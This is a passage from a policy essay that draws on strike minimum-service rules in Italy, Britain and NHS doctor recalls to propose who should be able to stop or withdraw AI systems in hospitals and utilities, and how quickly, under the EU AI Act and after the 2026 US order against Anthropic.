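An Italian union, Unione Sindacale di Base, challenged the system in complaint 208/2022 to the European Committee of Social Rights, which monitors how states apply the European Social Charter. The union alleged that the Commission routinely sets minimum services at the highest level the law allows. It also said that the Commission had asked it to call off strikes that coincided with culinary events in Perugia and Turin, and that the union had left those cities out of the strike to avoid penalties. The Committee's decision, published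 in March 2026, was partly in the union's favour.

| Part of the Italian system | Did it violate the Charter? | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Court review of the Commission's decisions | No | 13–2 |
| Minimum service in sectors that are not essential in the strict sense | Yes | Unanimous |
| Telling the employer, ten days ahead, how long the strike will last | Yes | 13–2 |
| Cooling-off and conciliation before a strike | No | 13–2 |
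| Compulsory gaps between strikes, and periods when nobody may strike | Yes, when applied to the overlong list of services | 13–2 |
| Orders from a minister or prefect to return to work | No | 11–4 |

The Committee objected mainly to the length of Italy's list of essential services. It did not object to leaving the details to negotiation and an expert commission, and it did not condemn the 50% limit, though it noted that the Commission was reviewing its minimum levels.

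The Committee's closest vote was on emergency powers. If a strike threatens serious and imminent harm to people's constitutional rights, a minister or a prefect (the government's local representative) can order strikers back to work after an attempt at conciliation. In urgent cases the official doesn't have to wait for the Commission's recommendation. The strikers have seven days to appeal to a court, but the order takes effect immediately. Most of the Committee accepted this because the law limits the power and courts can review it. Carmen Salcedo Beltrán, joined by Olivier De Schutter, objected that these officials have no duty to be impartial and may be parties to the disputes they decide.

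Any rule for AI will also have the problem they raise. Italy's impartial body takes weeks to impose a minimum service, while the officials who can act in an emergency may have a stake in the result.

### Britain's ministers

The Strikes (Minimum Service Levels) Act 2023 set no service levels itself but let British ministers set them by regulation in health, education, transport, border security, fire and rescue, and nuclear decommissioning. Once a minister had set a level, an employer could issue a "work notice" naming the staff who had to work. Named staff who still went on strike lost automatic protection from dismissal, and a union that did not comply could be sued for the employer's losses.

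Ministers made regulations for passenger trains, ambulances, border security and fire services, but none for hospital wards. When train drivers announced a series of strikes for February 2024, the companies affected decided not to impose the 40% minimum service the regulations allowed. Parliament repealed the Act on 18 December 2025.

The train companies presumably thought that forcing drivers to work would make the dispute worse. A minister can set a minimum service level quickly, but the people running the service have to apply it, and they may not if they had little say in choosing it. The arrangement was also hard to reconcile with the ILO's rule that an independent body should settle disagreements about the minimum, particularly in the National Health Service (NHS), where the government largely controls pay.

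### Recalling doctors from the picket line

When resident doctors strike in England, senior doctors cover for them. If the cover isn't enough, a hospital can ask the British Medical Association (BMA), the strikers' union, to let some strikers return to work. Both sides call this a derogation. In *Failures by parts of NHS management is putting strike safety process*, the BMA accused NHS England, the body that runs the health service there, of using such requests to justify the minimum service regulations.

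NHS England's *Patient safety mitigation process ahead of industrial action* (2025) sets out the procedure for recalling striking staff during the five-day strike of July 2025. A hospital that could not solve the problem locally had to take it to the clinical director of the service, then its own medical director, then the regional one. The request then went to a national team and, if the team agreed, to the BMA. Hospitals could not apply until the strike had started and the risk was present. The letter explained that recalls were not a way to avoid disruption.

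According to The Independent's *Hospitals make record number of requests for doctors to work during strikes*, NHS England had counted 58 requests for striking doctors to work by Monday, the fourth day of the strike. The BMA had approved eight and declined 23, while 15 had been dropped and 12 were still undecided. The BMA counted 47 requests, involving 125 doctors, and 16 approvals, some of which it later revoked. The BMJ's *Hospital leaders warned that failure to recall striking doctors risked patient safety* reported that in earlier rounds of strikes most hospitals had made no requests, and the union had turned down most of those it received.

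The record was set partly because NHS England had told hospitals to continue planned care, most of which they had cancelled in previous strikes. The two sides also disagreed about what counted as an emergency. NHS England's list covered essential cancer care at any stage. The BMA refused to release a doctor for a prostate biopsy service in Milton Keynes because it saw no urgent clinical need, according to *NHS chiefs and BMA in row over patient safety during doctors’ strike*. Both positions were defensible, since a biopsy is part of cancer care but a patient can usually wait five days for one. The two sides should have settled the point before the strike.

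Each side blamed the other for putting patients at risk. NHS England complained that the union had delayed or refused requests, and the union complained that hospitals had asked too late, when they already had too few doctors for emergency care. The totals cannot show who was right, because they don't measure how much danger patients faced when hospitals made each request.

One request is especially relevant to AI. The BMA claimed that a Sheffield hospital wanted its striking resident doctors back because its consultants could not use the new electronic records system. If so, the consultants could not fully replace the strikers, even though they were well qualified as doctors.

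The argument continued during the November 2025 strike, when NHS England wanted hospitals to deliver about 95% of planned operations and procedures, according to a BMA press release (BMA, 2025). Halfway through the strike, the head of NHS England wrote that early signs showed hospitals were achieving this (Mackey (2025), in *Midpoint update on NHS response to BMA industrial action*). The following month, the BMA was using its control over recalls to push for fewer planned operations. Its chair warned hospitals that the union would refuse a recall if they had not tried to pay or redeploy other doctors, or if they were still doing non-emergency work that tied up suitable staff (Dolphin (2025), in *Planning ahead of industrial action*).

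NHS England (2026) kept the 95% target and the same chain of approvals for the April 2026 strike. The dispute ended that June, after 15 rounds of strikes, when BMA members accepted an offer on pay and jobs (Ireland, 2026, *Resident doctors in England accept Government offer on pay and jobs*).

Throughout, a hospital could skip the chain of approvals only in a mass casualty event, when it could contact striking doctors directly and tell NHS England and the BMA at the same time. The BMA's *Resident doctors guide to industrial action in England* (2025) calls this a "failsafe bypass" and says any use of it would lead to an audit.

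### Too high and too late

NHS England's 95% was a management target that the strikers had no duty to help meet. A binding minimum at that level would make a strike almost ineffective, and an equally high one for AI would prevent a hospital from switching its system off. The hospital in the earlier example would have to read 380 of its 400 daily scans, but its radiologists can read only 320 without AI.

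Italy's normal limit of 50% would cap the required scans at 200. That leaves the hospital plenty of room, but it would still need a separate rule for urgent scans.

Decisions can also come too late. If each of the five stages in the English recall procedure took 20 minutes, the whole procedure would take 100. In that time the hospital would read about 28 scans with a faulty AI, and radiologists could reread them afterwards. But a patient whose heart stops has only a few minutes, so the procedure would be fast enough for an AI that reads scans and too slow for one that monitors patients for cardiac arrest.

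Courts are even slower. In April 2018 Italy's Guarantee Commission lengthened the minimum gap between local transport strikes to 20 days. In March 2023 the country's highest administrative court told the commission to reconsider because it had not justified the change carefully enough. By then unions had been working under the longer gap for almost five years.

### Who can withdraw an AI system now

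The European Union's AI Act divides formal powers to withdraw AI systems among four parties. Two of the four sets of rules do not apply yet because the rules on high-risk systems have been delayed.

| Who | What the Act provides | How fast | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (Article 26) | Must suspend a high-risk system that may present a risk, and tell the developer and the authority | Without undue delay | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
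| Developer (Article 20) | Must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system that breaks the rules, and tell operators | Immediately | The same dates |
| National authority (Article 79) | Can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, and can restrict it if the company does not comply | The company gets 15 working days at most | August 2026 |
| European Commission (Article 93) | Can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | No fixed time | August 2026 |

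A hospital can already switch off its own software without permission from the AI Act. Article 26 adds a duty to do so, but read literally, the duty is too simple. It makes no exception for a faulty heart monitor that is still better than the nurses' rounds that would replace it. The duty might not apply in such a case, because the definition of risk covers only danger beyond what is reasonable and acceptable. The hospital could argue that some extra danger is acceptable for the few hours it takes technicians to arrive. A night supervisor should not have to work out that argument alone, so regulators should settle the question in guidance before the duty begins.

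Article 20 requires the developer to tell operators when it disables a system but sets no notice period. That is right for a dangerous fault, but it also means that a hospital may learn of the shutdown only when the system stops working, unless its contract requires advance warning.

The national authority's 15 working days amount to three weeks. The authority must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before issuing an order, but it can skip this step when health or safety makes the matter urgent. It also has few requirements to enforce for high-risk systems for now, because the EU has postponed most of them. Many diagnostic programs are also medical devices, which national regulators can already order off the market under older law.

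The European Commission's power is the least direct, because it applies to the general-purpose model behind a hospital's note-writing software and not to the software itself. The Commission may hold talks with the developer before requesting that it withdraw the model, and can fine a developer that refuses. Article 93 does not require the Commission to consult the hospitals and utilities that use the model through other companies' products.

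None of the four articles provides for the operator, developer, staff and regulator to decide together. Article 20 comes closest, since it requires the developer of a risky system to investigate the cause of the risk with the operator that reported it.

### When the government took Claude away

Public cases of a developer or government withdrawing a general-purpose model from health or utility users seem to be rare. The clearest one from 2026 arose from a dispute over military use, not a fault. Anthropic had refused to let the American military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of US citizens or to guide fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology.

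Trump's order told agencies to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology but also announced a six-month phase-out for agencies that used the company's products at various levels, according to Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services chose the immediate cutoff, telling employees by email that they would lose access to Claude "as of today" (NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*). An employee of the FDA, which is part of the department, said the decision would wipe out 18 months of work.

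On 26 March a federal court in California paused the order, and the General Services Administration, which buys technology for the rest of the government, restored the earlier arrangements (GSA, 2026).

The health department's staff were bystanders to a quarrel about weapons and surveillance, much as patients are to a pay dispute. An email cut off their access the same day, which left them no time to object. But they were officials who probably lost time and had to leave projects unfinished, so we can infer little from their experience about what would happen on a hospital ward.

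The other American order, in June, had a wider effect. Anthropic responded by shutting off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, so the order, at least indirectly, took those models away from any hospital or utility that used them. No hospital or waterworks appears to have reported having to cut care or supply as a result, perhaps because Anthropic's other models stayed available.

An independent check can take weeks. The court acted 27 days after the February order, which is quick for a court. A hospital that wants protection from a political dispute should probably be able to manage for at least a month without any one developer's models. One case is weak evidence for that figure, but planning for a few days would clearly be too optimistic.

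### What nurses have asked for

Nurses' unions have mostly sought a say over AI before hospitals introduce it, and protection for nurses who disagree with it. National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the United States, published an AI bill of rights in 2024 that includes the rights to exercise professional judgment and to bargain collectively over the technology. Nurses who went on strike in New York City in January 2026 won AI safeguards in their new contracts, according to their union.

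A right to professional judgment would have helped the nurse in Nevada who objected to giving fluids to a dialysis patient. It lets a nurse disregard the software for one patient, but not switch it off for the whole ward. A nurse who overrides the same bad alert 30 times in a shift needs some way to get the software switched off.

European law gives staff fewer rights than these unions want. Once Article 26 applies, an employer will have to inform workers and their representatives before subjecting them to a high-risk system at work, but it will not have to negotiate with them or involve them in deciding when to stop the system.

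There are good reasons to involve staff more. They notice faults early, stand in for the AI, and know whether the plan's four substitute technicians are actually available or are only two people with other jobs. But a union that is trying to save technicians' jobs has a reason to exaggerate how many a fallback requires, just as a developer has a reason to play down a fault. The BMA used its veto over recalls to press its case against planned operations during strikes. It may have been right about the danger, but other unions with a veto would probably use it the same way. Staff should help to write the plan and be free to raise the alarm, but they should not be able to block a withdrawal or a restart on their own.

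### Letting the person on shift decide

The quickest arrangement is to let whoever is on duty stop the AI and explain afterwards. The English bypass for mass casualties works this way, since the hospital calls the doctors and notifies the union at the same time. Only this arrangement is fast enough for control AI. For example, a waterworks operator who sees the chlorine dose climbing should disconnect the controller before phoning anybody.

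The objection is that the person on shift may be wrong, and wrongly stopping a few functions could kill someone. An instruction written in advance for each system can deal with most of this risk. For the heart monitor, it might require staff to wait for the technicians before disconnecting it, unless the monitor first misses a set number of emergencies, such as two in an hour. The person on shift still has to judge whether something is wrong, but doesn't have to weigh the whole hospital's interests on the spot.

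Authority can also depend on how much a stop would affect. A nurse might be able to stop an alert on her own ward, while the duty manager decides for the whole hospital. If three wards stop the same system on one night, the duty manager should get an automatic notice, since the fault is probably in the software.

The review afterwards has to cover decisions to leave a system on as well as decisions to stop it. If managers investigate only the stops, staff will soon learn that doing nothing is safer for them. A good review would pick some nights when alarms looked odd and nobody acted, and find out why. Managers should not discipline staff who followed the instruction in good faith, even if the AI turns out to have been working.

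### Agreeing a plan beforehand

The person on shift needs a plan that was agreed before the incident, because negotiating one during it would take too long. The plan would set the minimum service, what to do with each system, and how soon substitutes must arrive. The operator would contribute its knowledge of its patients or network, and the developer would contribute its knowledge of how the software fails, including faults seen at other sites. Staff would explain how the work is done in practice, and a regulator could compare the plan with those of other operators.

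That list leaves out the people the minimum service is meant to protect. Italy requires its Commission to hear users' organisations. That rule would be easy to copy, and patients might raise points the others miss. Dialysis patients, for instance, could explain how long they can safely wait if a hospital postpones their appointments.

As in Italy, the regulator could impose provisional terms when one party refuses to agree, and these would apply until the parties reach a deal. A developer might stall over a clause that requires it to keep a service running during a billing dispute, or an operator might hold out for a minimum of 95%. Five weeks is an acceptable time for this if the hospital has not yet started using the AI, so the best time to negotiate is before the purchase. The hospital has much less bargaining power once it has moved its technicians to other jobs.

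The main difficulty is the amount of work. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and no regulator could meet with each one. Italy's unions and employers negotiate many of their rules for a whole sector, and water utilities could likewise adopt a common plan and fill in their own figures for storage, staff and manual output. The regulator would check the common plan closely and only a sample of the local figures. Some small utilities would get their figures wrong, and drills would be the most likely way to catch the errors.

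### Taking disputes to an independent body

Some disagreements will remain. A hospital may say that a developer disabled the software over money, while the developer says it found a safety problem. Staff may think a hospital has set its minimum too high. As with strikes, somebody with no stake in the outcome should settle these disagreements.

Such a body can work faster than the courts if it exists before the dispute. Under its emergency arbitration rules, the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce aims to appoint an arbitrator within 24 hours, and the arbitrator should decide within five days. A panel for hospitals and utilities could use similar deadlines. Until the panel decided, the developer would keep the software running unless it reported a dangerous fault. If it did, it would have to send the panel its evidence the same day, and the penalty for a false report should be larger than the unpaid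 bill.

A five-day wait is tolerable for most office software but much too long for a heart monitor, so an emergency stop should never need an independent body's approval. Such a body would also have little power over a national government, and a hospital that received an order like the American ones would still have to go to court.

| Decision | Time available | Who should make it |
|---|---|---|
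| Disconnect a controller that is overdosing chlorine | Minutes | The person on shift |
| Stop a faulty heart monitor | Minutes to hours | The person on shift, following the agreed instruction |
| Stop AI that reads routine scans | Hours to a day | The head of the department, after hearing from staff |
| Disable a faulty version at every site | Hours | The developer, which warns operators as it acts |
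| Order a product off the market | Days to weeks | The regulator, after checking which operators lack a fallback |
| Settle a dispute over payment or a safety claim | About a week, with an interim rule | The independent body |
| Set or change the minimum service | Weeks | The parties to the plan, or the regulator if they fail |

Restarting the AI is rarely urgent while the fallback is working, so more people can be involved than in the decision to stop it. The developer should show what it repaired, and staff should compare the AI's output with their own work for a while before they rely on it again. Tired substitutes and a growing backlog will be the main sources of pressure to hurry. A manager who is short of staff will find it hard to resist that pressure, so the plan should require a second signature from someone who does not run the rota. If the fallback starts to fail before these checks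 are finished, the choice is again between a doubtful AI and inadequate cover, and the person on shift may have to make it.
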